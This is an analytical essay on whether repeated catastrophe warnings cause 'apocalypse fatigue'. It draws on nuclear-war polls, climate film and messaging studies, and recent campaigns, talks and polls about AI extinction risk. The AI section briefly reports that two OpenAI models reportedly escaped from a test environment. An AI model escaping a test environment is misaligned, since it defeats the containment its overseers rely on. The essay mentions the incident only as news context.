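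Word Spy defines apocalypse fatigue as reduced interest in environmental problems "due to frequent dire warnings about those problems". A poll that shows falling interest is therefore not enough to show fatigue, because interest can fall for many reasons. In one of the dictionary's examples, from December 2009, a San Diego newspaper reported signs of apocalypse fatigue alongside a poll in which, for the first time in 25 years, most Americans ranked economic concerns above environmental ones. But unemployment was then about 10%, and people who feared for their jobs had a good reason to put the economy first, however few climate warnings they had heard.

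Nordhaus and Shellenberger later made a different claim, quoted in Roll Call's *Taking Action on Climate Change* (2014), that more than a decade of research suggested frightening appeals about the climate "inspire denial, fatalism and polarization". That would make a warning harmful the first time somebody hears it, whereas fatigue takes repetition. They called this the scholarly consensus and cited a 2009 study that found shocking images catch people's attention without making them feel personally involved. *Evolution of the Knowledge Mapping of Climate Change Communication Research*, a review of the field, describes the same study but reports that scholars disagree about fear appeals. The pooled experiments on fear, which found no conditions in which it reliably backfired, also count against a consensus.

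### Boredom and numbness

The economist Anthony Downs had described a similar pattern in his 1972 article "Up and Down with Ecology". As Simonpoli (2023) summarises his issue-attention cycle, a bad situation goes largely unnoticed for some time. Then a striking event alarms the public, which becomes eager to fix it quickly. Interest declines when people find out how much a solution would cost them, and after that the problem gets only occasional bursts of attention.

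Downs thought the decline in attention had several causes. In a passage reproduced by the blog Thingfinder (2018), he writes that some people get discouraged, some feel threatened by the subject and suppress thoughts of it, and some get bored. By then a newer issue is usually competing for their attention. This description is believable, but it would fit almost any fall in attention. Downs was also writing about domestic problems that hurt a minority much more than everyone else, whereas nuclear war in 1983 was a threat to nearly everyone that was not yet causing similar suffering.

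Downs's account is less gloomy than the idea of fatigue, because he thought that problems that had been through the issue-attention cycle almost always got more attention afterwards than before. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested the theory on the American government and found that official activity in a policy area usually peaked at the same time as public concern or immediately after it. So a short burst of attention may last long enough for the government to act.

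The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton attributed public calm to psychic numbing, which Lifton (2025) defines as "the inability or disinclination to feel". He interviewed survivors of Hiroshima and argued, in a 1964 article and a 1968 book, that they had deadened their feelings in order to carry on. He believed that the mere prospect of nuclear war did something similar to everyone else. In an interview on Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton*, he said that Americans had taken in the danger of the hydrogen bomb and then suppressed it, so that the fear persisted outside their awareness. He also thought some nuclear fear was appropriate, so numbing gave him no reason to want fewer warnings.

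Numbing is hard to disprove because people who say they don't worry about nuclear war may be numb rather than unafraid. Fiske suspected that some psychologists had misread the public because of what she called the false consensus bias, the tendency to assume that other people share one's attitudes. A researcher who thinks about nuclear war every day may more readily believe that calm people are suppressing terror than that they seldom think about it. Fiske added that it isn't irrational for people to be calm if they are right that they can do nothing.

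People can also be calm for different reasons. In preliminary survey results that Fiske cites, Hamilton and colleagues found a group they called romanticists, who worried little because they trusted human goodness to prevent a war. Another group also reported little anxiety, but they thought war was quite possible and impossible to prevent, and had decided to work for the good of humanity in the meantime. A poll that measured only worry would not distinguish these two groups.

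### Four reasons a new warning may do little

People tend to talk about apocalypse fatigue when a new warning has little effect. One possible reason is that the audience has got used to the threat, so each warning frightens them less than the last. Of the four explanations, only this one requires that earlier warnings wore people out. To test it, a researcher could randomly assign people to see either a series of warnings over several months or none, then show everyone the same new film. If those who saw the series reacted less, repetition would be the cause, and some of their reaction should return after a long break from the subject.

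Alternatively, people may still be afraid and avoid the subject for that reason. They would report a lot of worry when an interviewer raised it, but change the channel when it came up on the news. Surveys alone would not show this, so researchers would also need records of what people watched and read, and a way to tell whether they turned away because they were upset or because they preferred something else.

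Other worries may also crowd the threat out. HuffPost's *Climate Change Is A Major Threat To Us All* describes the idea of a "finite pool of worry", in which a person has only so much concern to divide among dangers. If so, fewer people would name the threat as the country's main problem while another problem was pressing, and more would name it again once that problem eased. If people still report as much worry as before when asked about the threat on its own, only its rank has changed, which is a milder form of crowding out.

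Finally, there may be a ceiling effect, as there was with support for the freeze. Polls would then stay flat at a high level, although a warning would still affect the minority who had not been concerned before. This would not be fatigue, because nobody would have lost interest.

These four explanations all assume that the danger looks as serious as ever. Concern also falls when people decide, sometimes correctly, that a threat has receded.

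### After the test ban

Americans' interest in nuclear war fell most sharply after 1963. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) cites Gallup polls in which 64% of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, and 16% did in 1965. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had drawn hundreds of delegates, disbanded in 1964 after only 25 turned up.

The fall followed about a decade of constant warnings, so if repeated warnings wear people out, they should have done so in this period. Schools held air-raid drills, and scientists warned that fallout from weapons tests would cause leukaemia. In the film *Them!*, twelve-foot ants crawl out of a test site in New Mexico. In 1959 radioactive strontium began to show up in wheat and milk, and the Kennedy administration later distributed 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet.

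People did respond to the warnings while they were at their height. By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt to nuclear tests. That December the head of civil defence told the cabinet that *On the Beach*, a film about the last survivors of a nuclear war, was harmful because it left people feeling "utter hopelessness". Five months later thousands attended a rally against the arms race at Madison Square Garden in New York, and 5,000 of them then marched to the United Nations.

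Interest collapsed only after the Senate ratified the Partial Test Ban Treaty in September 1963. Tests moved underground, the danger of fallout receded, and the superpowers were on better terms than during the Cuban missile crisis a year before. The arms race went on, and the United States carried out more tests in the five years after the treaty than in the five years before. But Boyer thinks the loss of fear had some rational basis, since people judge the danger partly by how likely anyone is to use the weapons.

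Boyer also thinks people got used to the bomb. As early as 1946 Bernard Baruch, who had presented America's plan for international control of atomic energy, said that familiarity made existing conditions "seem less and less threatening". But after 1963 people had much less to get used to, because magazines printed far fewer articles about nuclear weapons and far fewer novels and films appeared. Boyer notes that less coverage made the subject easier to forget, which is nearly the opposite of people being worn out by too much of it.

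There are signs that the fear persisted. When a power failure blacked out the Northeast in November 1965, many people assumed that a nuclear war had begun. Lifton would call that the fear beneath the numbness, although a person who seldom thinks about war may also think of it first in a blackout. Boyer's main objection to numbing is that, if the bomb always numbs people, numbing cannot explain why Americans were active in some years and passive in others. In the later 1960s the Vietnam War gave peace activists a more urgent cause, which probably explains some of the quiet about nuclear weapons.

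Strong public reactions to the warnings of the early 1980s don't show whether repeated warnings wear people out. People who have got used to something can become sensitive to it again after a long break, and many of those who marched in 1982 had been children, or not yet born, in 1963. A simpler explanation is that Americans became alarmed when relations with Moscow got worse, as they had in the 1950s.

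### What the polls of the 1980s can show

The best series on worry comes from polls for *Time*, which asked whether the possibility of nuclear war "worries you personally a lot, a little, or not at all". Powell reports that 51% of people said "a lot" in June 1983, 59% in late September and 60% in early December, after the film. If each poll interviewed about 1,000 people, chance would not usually produce a change of more than about 4 points. The eight-point rise over the summer is therefore probably real, but the one-point rise in the autumn is too small to distinguish from chance.

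The most likely cause of the summer rise is the Soviet attack on the Korean airliner on 1 September, which apparently frightened more people than *The Day After* and nuclear winter combined. Powell suggests that worry may have reached a saturation point by then, since 86% of people were already worrying at least a little. But in December 25% said they worried only a little, and the film could have moved some of them to "a lot".

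The difference in content is probably a better explanation than fatigue. Unlike the film, the airliner gave people a reason to think war had become more likely. A public tired of the subject would have taken less notice of the airliner too.

People also stayed worried about nuclear war. In November 1985, two years after the film, nearly eight in ten said it worried them at least a little. If repeated warnings had been wearing people down, we would expect worry to have fallen more steeply over those two years, when the peace movement talked about little else.

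Some polls probably overstate how many people deliberately avoided thinking about nuclear war. In 1981, 47% told *Newsweek* that they tried to put it out of their minds, and by March 1982 the figure was 49%. But the question let people say only that they thought and worried about nuclear war frequently, that they were concerned but tried to put it out of mind, or that they thought it unlikely and so didn't worry. Someone who was concerned but just busy with other things fit none of these answers and would probably have chosen the second.

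These polls also came before much of the warning, including the New York rally, the autumn referendums and *The Day After*. After the film, fewer people said they put the threat out of mind. If vivid warnings drove people to avoid a subject, one would expect that number to rise.

The evidence for crowding out is more direct. Most Americans were worrying a lot about nuclear war in December 1983, but only 18% named it as the country's main concern, well behind the economy. So most of those who worried a lot thought something else was more pressing. The gap was narrowest in 1985, when fewer people named the economy, as crowding out predicts.

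Beliefs about the likelihood of war are harder to trace. Powell combined 44 poll questions from 1980 to 1991 and found that the average share who thought nuclear war likely or inevitable peaked in 1982. But that peak was 40%, against 39% in 1983, and results varied much more than that from question to question. Some questions asked about the next few years, one about the next five to ten, and others whether war was inevitable at any time. Someone who expected a war in forty years would answer no to the first kind and yes to the last. The lowest figure, 12.5% in 1986, comes from a single survey that asked two questions, one of them about a war with China.

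We can't tell from Powell's averages whether expectations peaked in 1982 or 1983. The averages are more useful for showing the long decline, to 22.5% in 1991. Gallup polls quoted in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* also show a decline. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or higher, and by 1989 only 29% did. By then the superpowers had signed a treaty to destroy their medium-range missiles and the Cold War was ending. People had good reason to feel safer, so the decline is no evidence that they had tired of warnings.

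The same paper gives a reason to take the answers seriously. In telephone surveys in 1990, people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving money. The surveys can't show that the fear caused people to save less, but since the two were linked, people probably weren't expressing fear just to be polite to the interviewer.

### Climate films and frightening messages

Climate change should be a better test of fatigue than nuclear war, because the warnings have continued for more than thirty years and no treaty has ended them. But most of the research measures the effect of a single film or message.

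Anthony Leiserowitz studied American reactions to *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film in which a sudden change in ocean currents freezes much of the Northern Hemisphere. He surveyed the public around the time of its release and compared viewers with non-viewers, adjusting for differences such as politics. Viewers were more worried about global warming, more willing to do something about it and more likely to consider it a government priority. But only about one adult in ten saw the film at the cinema, and national opinion hardly changed.

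People chose whether to see the film, so some of the difference between viewers and non-viewers may have existed beforehand, and adjusting for politics removes only part of that bias. Even so, the result is some evidence against fatigue. American newspapers had been warning about global warming since the late 1980s, yet a film with absurd science apparently still affected its audience.

Rachel Howell studied viewers of *The Age of Stupid*, a 2009 British film in which a man in the ruined world of 2055 looks back at documentary footage from our own time. She questioned them before the film, immediately afterwards, and again 10 to 14 weeks later. Immediately after the film, they were more concerned about climate change, more motivated to act and more confident that they could make a difference. These effects had gone by the last questionnaire, although some viewers had changed their behaviour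 in the meantime.

A film's fading effect is easy to mistake for fatigue. Suppose a viewer's concern is 8 out of 10 before a film, 9 straight after it and 8 three months later. The film's effect has worn off, but she is as concerned as she was before it. Fatigue would mean that her concern fell to 7, or that the next film raised it by less than this one did. Howell's study did not test for either, and neither did the studies of *The Day After*, which found the same quick rise in attention and return to normal within weeks.

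Howell's audience was also unusual. Before seeing the film, they were already very concerned, knew a good deal about cutting their emissions and were often in touch with campaign groups. They had little room to become more concerned, and the people a film might have influenced more had mostly not gone to see it.

The largest experiment avoids that problem by assigning messages at random. Madalina Vlasceanu and an international team (2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One gave people frightening facts about the effects of climate change, written like gloomy news reports. Others had people write a letter to a member of a future generation, or tried to make climate change seem closer to their own lives.

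The frightening message increased people's willingness to share climate information by about 12%, more than any other approach. Other approaches worked better for belief in climate change and support for climate policies, but the largest gains were only 2.3% and 2.6%. The researchers also offered to plant trees if people completed a tedious task of picking out numbers on a screen. None of the 11 approaches made people do more of this task, and several made them do less.

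The sharing result is evidence against avoidance, at least in the short term, since people who want to escape a subject don't usually share it. The small gains in belief are consistent with a ceiling effect, because average belief was already about 86 on a scale from 0 to 100. But each person saw one message once, so the experiment shows how people who had lived through years of climate warnings reacted to one more. It can't show whether they would have reacted more strongly without the earlier warnings, as there was no one without that history to compare them with.

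If Michaels were right that each warning must be hyped more than the last, stronger words should by now work better than milder ones. In 2019, *The Guardian* changed its style guide to prefer "climate emergency" or "climate crisis" to "climate change". Young (2025), writing for the British Psychological Society, reported mixed evidence on whether such words make a difference.

### Boredom and avoiding the news

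Recent studies have started to ask people directly whether they are tired of a subject. *Climate change boredom* (Petrescu-Mag, Petrescu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of Romanians and found that the more bored people were by climate change, the less inclined they were to act on it. Six factors together accounted for about 67% of the differences in boredom. They included people's beliefs about climate change, their commitment to dealing with it, whether they thought they could cooperate with others, and how much they thought it affected health.

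The team suggest that repeated exposure to similar messages may cause boredom, but they did not set out to test this. The factors they did find suggest other causes. Someone who doubts that climate change is serious, for example, is likely to find the subject dull the first time he hears about it. The team also surveyed people only once, so the results can't show whether boredom weakened people's intentions to act or whether people who had no intention of acting found the subject boring.

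Questionnaires about fatigue have a similar problem. *Toward a unified understanding of climate anxiety* (2025) measures fatigue with two statements adapted from a Covid-19 pandemic scale, one about losing the drive to do something about the climate and the other about being tired of the subject. The first makes sense only for someone who once had the drive, but a lifelong sceptic could agree strongly with the second. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to follow people over time to see whether those who started out concerned came to agree with the second statement.

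The pandemic is the best-known case of people tiring of a threat. *From perception to action in public health emergencies* (2026) separates the gradual loss of motivation during a long crisis from deliberate avoidance of threatening or overwhelming information. Much of pandemic fatigue, however, was reluctance to keep following rules such as wearing a mask and staying away from friends. Those rules were a daily burden, while hearing about nuclear war or the climate only puts people in a bad mood. *The Role of Fear, Hope, Message Fatigue, and Message Shocking Value* (2026), an experiment with messages about monitoring sewage for the virus, examined tiredness with the messages themselves. People who were less tired of the messages supported the policy more, but that is a correlation, and supporters of a policy may simply mind hearing about it less.

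News avoidance has become more common. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025, which covers 48 countries and territories, 40% of people said they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29% in 2017. The most common reason was that it put them in a bad mood. Others said that the amount of news wore them out, or that there was nothing they could do with the information. This is better evidence of deliberate avoidance than the *Newsweek* polls of the early 1980s, because people gave their reasons. But the survey covers news of every kind, so it doesn't show that warnings about any particular catastrophe drive people away.

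According to Eurac Research's *Climate crisis*, climate coverage fell by 25% on the main American television networks in 2024 and by an average of 16% in daily newspapers worldwide. The article treats this as a symptom of "climate fatigue" in society. That is possible, but the American presidential election and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza may have displaced climate stories from limited airtime that year, so coverage may have fallen without viewers getting tired of it.

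### How much of the idea survives

Crowding out has the most support, at least as an explanation of what people attend to and name as their main concern. Besides the polls of 1983 and 2009, the Australian bushfires of 2019–20 offer some evidence. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Psychic Numbing and Climate Change* reports that donations and activism surged during the fires and fell sharply within months, and attributes the fall partly to numbing. But the fires ended as Covid-19 arrived, and by March 2020 Australians were under lockdown. The pandemic alone seems enough to explain why people stopped going to climate protests.

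Competing concerns seem to crowd out attention more than worry. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) questioned the same British people in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that the pandemic had reduced their concern about climate change. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, but it fits the Americans who worried a lot about nuclear war in December 1983 and still put the economy first.

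Ceiling effects also explain many of the null results, especially for messages that tell people what most of them already believe. Support for the nuclear freeze and belief in climate change were both high before the studies. A campaigner who gets no result in these circumstances may need a different message or audience, but has no reason to think the old message did harm.

The evidence that catastrophe warnings cause avoidance is mixed. Many people turn away from unpleasant news, and some say so. But *The Day After* made people less likely to put nuclear war out of mind, and a frightening climate message made people more willing to spread the word. If warnings do cause avoidance, they probably do so mainly among people who feel they can do nothing, as fear-appeal theory predicts, and averages across the whole audience would hide the effect.

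Getting used to the threat is what most people mean by apocalypse fatigue, and it has the weakest evidence of the four. None of these studies compared people who had heard many warnings with similar people who had heard few. The long American silence on nuclear weapons began with a treaty, so familiarity may not explain it. Baruch's remark about familiarity is still plausible, since people do get used to living near volcanoes and busy roads. An experiment to test it would not be difficult. Perhaps a thousand volunteers would be enough, with some watching a film a month for half a year, the rest watching none, and everyone watching the same new film at the end.

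## Films and stories about AI takeover

People who fear an AI takeover often cite *The Day After* as an example of what one film can do. Some of them have asked for a film that would do the same for AI, and supporters of a documentary that opened in March 2026 hoped it would be that film. Few people went to see it. The warning about AI that reached the largest audience was a researcher's resignation message six months later.

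### Calls for a "Day After" about AI

*Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, lays out a fairly detailed plan for a film about the danger of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any mental task a person can. According to the post, most people associate the danger with *The Terminator* and dismiss it, technical articles will never persuade them, and a well-made disaster film may be the only thing that can.

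The film would open in mid-2025, with clumsy chatbots and a public busy with wars and celebrities. AI would improve slowly, then very quickly, and the world would end only in the last few minutes, so that viewers felt how exponential growth works. The companies and their bosses would be thinly disguised versions of real ones. People would die in ways that are easy to imagine, for example from drones carrying biological weapons, after governments had got used to drones doing routine jobs. The script would also mention policies such as limits on computing power and compulsory safety tests before a model's release.

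The policies would give viewers something to support, which *The Day After* did not. The sudden ending might be a weakness, because a film that kills everyone in its closing minutes has no aftermath to show. Viewers in 1983 learned most about the aftermath, which took up half of *The Day After*, and they did not come away thinking war more likely. This film would have to convince people that the disaster could happen, and there is less evidence that a drama can do that.

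The post's historical examples are weaker than they look. It repeats the story that *The Day After* contributed to a reversal in Reagan's policy, and it credits *The Day After Tomorrow* with changing voting patterns, though national opinion on the climate hardly moved. It also credits *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of killer drones, with prompting policy debates and regulations on autonomous weapons, but governments began discussing those weapons at the United Nations in 2014, three years before the film came out.

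One reader suggested a story that keeps restarting. A worried man tries research, protest and lobbying in turn, and the world ends each time, until countries agree to use nuclear weapons against anyone who builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. That might be a good film, but most of it would show ordinary people's efforts failing, and the research on fear suggests that what helps is evidence that a remedy works. Another reader pointed out that Hollywood was already making two thrillers about rogue AI, one directed by Joe Wright, so campaigners might not have to pay for one.

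Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, co-founders of the American campaign group the Center for Humane Technology, have made the comparison with 1983 most publicly. In the group's podcast episode *A Conversation with the Team Behind "The AI Doc"*, released the week the documentary opened, Raskin said the two of them had wanted "a Day After for AI" for years. Harris accepted that the 1983 film was no magic bullet, but said it had "crystallized a mass movement against nuclear weapons". However, the mass movement came before the film, as the freeze campaign had held its biggest rally the previous year.

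Harris also made a better argument, which does not depend on changing anyone's opinion. He wants a film to create common knowledge, meaning that people know something and know that others know it. A man who worries about AI may keep quiet at dinner because his family talk only about how useful it is. If they have all seen the same film, he can bring it up. This could matter a good deal to a public that is already worried, but only if many people see the film and know that many others have seen it. *The Day After* met this condition because nearly half the country watched it on the same evening.

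### *The AI Doc* and its audience

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* is a documentary about the debate over AI, in which takeover is one of several possible futures. It follows one of its directors, Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father and wants to know what kind of world his child will live in. Researchers tell him how the technology works and how it might kill everyone. His wife sends him to find some hope, and he meets people who expect AI to cure diseases. He then talks to the heads of three of the five leading AI companies, who do not reassure him.

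The film's producers say this was partly forced on them. Daniel Kwan, who co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, said on the podcast that nuclear war has one obvious worst case that a film can simply show. AI, he said, touches so many parts of life that "you could make a million movies", so the team built theirs around a single family. Viewers in 1983 already knew what a missile did, whereas a film about AI takeover has to pick one of many routes to disaster, and viewers who find that route silly may dismiss the others too.

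*The AI Doc* took $646,020 in 786 American cinemas on its opening weekend, and its takings fell 61% the next weekend (The Numbers, 2026). Its two-week total was $1,271,825. At about $12 a ticket, that is roughly 106,000 people in cinemas, or one for every 950 who watched *The Day After* in 1983. The average cinema sold fewer than 70 tickets over the opening weekend.

Others have since streamed it on Peacock, and the trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's April 2026 article *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. But people who stream a film on different nights, without knowing who else has seen it, gain little of the common knowledge Harris wanted. To try to make up for this, the Center for Humane Technology's web page *The AI Doc* offers viewers a discussion guide and invites them to join what it calls the Human Movement.

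Campaigners have found larger audiences by paying video creators who already have them. ControlAI, a British group, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, the Inquirer reports. A video it paid an established YouTuber to make got 1.6 million, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has funded 30 such projects. A fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of what they made concerned AI's effects on society. The article doesn't report how many viewers changed their minds, and a view may last only a few seconds.

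### Tests of talks and articles

Tests of AI warnings have mostly used talks and short texts, which are cheaper than films. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026, where they were also the two people on stage. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, spoke about his book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raised objections and took questions from the floor.

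Before and after the event, which took about an hour, they asked the audience how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. Of those 89, 54 gave the same answer twice. The average, using the midpoint of each bracket, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% bracket to the 60–80% one, which makes the shift look larger than it was.

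Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. If people had answered carelessly, about as many would have raised it as lowered it, so something about the event influenced them. It could have been the arguments, or a wish to agree with a speaker they had just listened to for an hour, though the survey was anonymous.

The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to show much, but a talk that persuades newcomers and not experts could be good teaching or one-sided advocacy, and the survey doesn't show which.

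The audience was also far from typical, putting the risk at about 50% before Soares spoke. When 1,321 AI researchers were asked a similar question in a 2023 survey, the median answer was 5% and the average 16%, though that question did not ask them to assume that nobody would slow development down. Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard audience already agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority, so agreement had little room to rise, and it reached 96% afterward. Kestin and Soares did not question anyone again later, so it is unknown whether the change lasted.

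Noah Wilson, who was taking a course on AI safety, tested four short texts on 100 Americans, 20 of whom were his friends and family. One text reported experts' worries, one explained why an AI might follow its goals too literally, one compared superintelligence to a familiar situation, and one told a story in which people gradually lose control. Each person read one text, which took about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said it had made them more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about as many said they were more in favour of federal regulation.

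These figures are probably too high. Wilson asked people how much their concern had changed instead of measuring it before and after, and someone who has just read an alarming article can easily guess the expected answer. He also had no comparison group that read something unrelated. He cites a "moderate" effect size of 0.228 as evidence that reading the texts shifted people, but that statistic measures how much the four texts differed in their effects, not how much they changed people's concern overall.

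The comparison between the texts is more interesting for anyone planning a film. The story about gradual loss of control produced the largest average shift, 1.88 on his scale, and the explanation of literal goals produced the smallest, 1.24. With about 25 readers for each text, differences that large could easily arise by chance. Even if the true differences were as large as the ones he measured, a study of this size would more likely than not have missed them. Still, his result is some reason to run a larger test comparing stories with arguments.

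The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, has run a series of surveys of people before and after they see a news article or video about AI. Its measure was better than Wilson's in that it asked people, without mentioning AI, to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. In its early research, more than nine in ten people left AI off the list and named threats such as climate change, pandemics and asteroids. An open question shows what people think of unprompted, and makes it harder for them to answer just to please the researchers. But people who have just watched a video about AI will have AI in mind, so their answers straight afterwards are weak evidence of what they would write a month later.

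YouGov's polls suggest that older fears still come first. YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adults to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic.

### Extinction against jobs and children

Campaigners disagree about whether to talk about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that they mostly shouldn't. Two of the four people who wrote it work for the Seismic Foundation, which former marketers set up to raise public concern about AI, so the advice comes from within the movement.

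They give three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and remember information better when it relates to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* have portrayed it with killer robots and heroes, which makes the subject seem like material for supervillain stories. They note that *The Day After* might count against their argument, since it too showed an unprecedented catastrophe, but reply that in 1983 millions of people still remembered bombed cities from the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima.

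That reply is reasonable, but it assumes the film changed opinion and policy. Schofield and Pavelchak, cited as evidence for this, found changes in feeling and intention instead. If *The Day After* barely moved policy views, there is less of an effect to explain away.

To test their advice, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages in October 2025, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times. On average, jobs ranked first, followed closely by children. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or next to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

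This method ranks messages against one another but doesn't measure whether any of them works. Suppose a message about jobs would get 30 in 100 people to sign a petition, and a message about extinction would get 20. The extinction message would lose nearly every comparison but still recruit 20 people. The ranking would look the same if the numbers were 3 and 2. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by adding a group that reads no message and counting how many people in each group sign a real petition.

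The focus groups showed another problem with the team's advice. People cared a great deal about their jobs, but they seldom saw the threat as a political issue and tended to think it was up to them to retrain. So even a vivid, personal worry can fail to make someone write to Congress. Messages about harm to children avoid this problem, since few parents think a child should cope alone, and these messages also did about equally well however they were worded.

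Trippenbach and colleagues also wrote that years of prominent warnings about extinction had drawn little public interest, and that searches for "AI extinction" had stayed very low. Ten months later, a warning about extinction dominated the news.

### Opinion before September 2026

Americans' worry about AI ending humanity fell after April 2023, then rose again in 2025. In YouGov (2023), a poll of 20,810 adults that April, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. By the end of 2024, the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, which describes a survey that asked 1,110 people the same question. The ten-point drop is about three times what chance would produce between samples of those sizes. The first poll came a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when the subject was new to most people, and they worried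 less in the quieter period that followed. YouGov reported that concern grew again between March and June 2025.

Poll results on AI extinction depend heavily on how the question is worded. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% of the 1,770 adults YouGov polled in October 2025 thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. The following summer The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 voters and found that only about a quarter thought AI extinction likely. Opinion can't have halved in eight months while the news about AI got more alarming. Most people have probably never estimated the probability themselves, so the wording influences their answers.

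In the same poll by The Argument, roughly one in four voters thought AI would probably wipe out humanity, but just 6% put AI among the top two issues for the government to deal with. This may be because people think the danger is a long way off, or assume that politicians can do nothing about it. The Argument's analysts worried that only a crisis would raise the issue's priority.

Some people who expect machines to destroy them still use chatbots, which 85% of users in the October 2025 poll found at least somewhat helpful. This is less of a contradiction than SmarterArticles, a personal blog, suggests. Giving up a chatbot does nothing measurable to prevent a takeover, just as a person worried about missiles in 1983 gained nothing by refusing to follow the news. These users' behaviour shows that they see no useful action open to them as consumers, but it is weak evidence of how strongly they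 believe machines will destroy them.

Americans already agreed widely on policy. In a May poll, 71% said AI was moving too fast, including 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans (YouGov, 2026). In August, the Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and that concern was growing among the young.

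### The warning of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic after four months and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Coxon's post had 142 million views within about a day and a half. Fewer people than that saw it, since one person can account for several views, but news coverage then reached many who never saw the post.

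More senior people had said much the same. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares Coxon's post with those of Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. Leike's post got 6.1 million views, and Sharma's got about one million in two days. Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely.

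Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the difference. Americans had turned against data centres in the first months of 2026, mainly over local costs such as electricity bills, so by September many already disliked the industry. Coxon's post may also have set off what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more believable because they keep hearing it. This can happen with true claims as easily as false ones. If so, chance could explain much of why Coxon's post took off and Sharma's did not.

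The anger over data centres fits the Seismic team's view that people respond to harms close to home. But Coxon wrote about extinction, and the post drew far more attention than messages about jobs or children had. Perhaps concrete grievances make people willing to listen to a more abstract warning. Circumstances had also changed. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the government to help control the pace of development, after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test environment. Coxon and Hubinger also had an authority that a screenwriter lacks, because they knew the technology from the inside.

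The polls that followed show widespread alarm. In a Politico poll, 17% of Americans called it nearly certain that AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk seriously high and a third called it moderate, while 48% wanted companies to suspend development. Anadolu Ajansı's *Anket* and the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) both reported the poll, the latter in English. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned.

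It is much harder to say how much of this Coxon's warning caused. No pollster seems to have asked the public the same question about extinction just before and just after 8 September. Quinnipiac's 73% is hard to compare with the 41% who told YouGov earlier in the year that they were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Quinnipiac asked whether future AI "could potentially threaten" survival, and a cautious person can agree to that without expecting extinction.

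Where there is a fair comparison, opinion moved little. In the September poll, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and Quinnipiac University notes that this had hardly changed since its own poll in March. Because the question is about daily life, someone who had come to fear extinction could still have given the same answer. In October, 64% told the AP-NORC polling centre that AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). That is lower than YouGov's 71% in May, but YouGov's published answers add up to 100% without counting people who weren't sure, which would raise its figure. Even so, there is no sign of a large jump.

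Support for regulation was so high that it could hardly have grown. Quinnipiac University found that 91% favoured guardrails for AI and 86% favoured making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. It also found that 30% thought companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% thought companies should slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Politico found more support for suspending development (48%) than Quinnipiac did for stopping it (30%), probably because Quinnipiac also offered the choice of slowing down.

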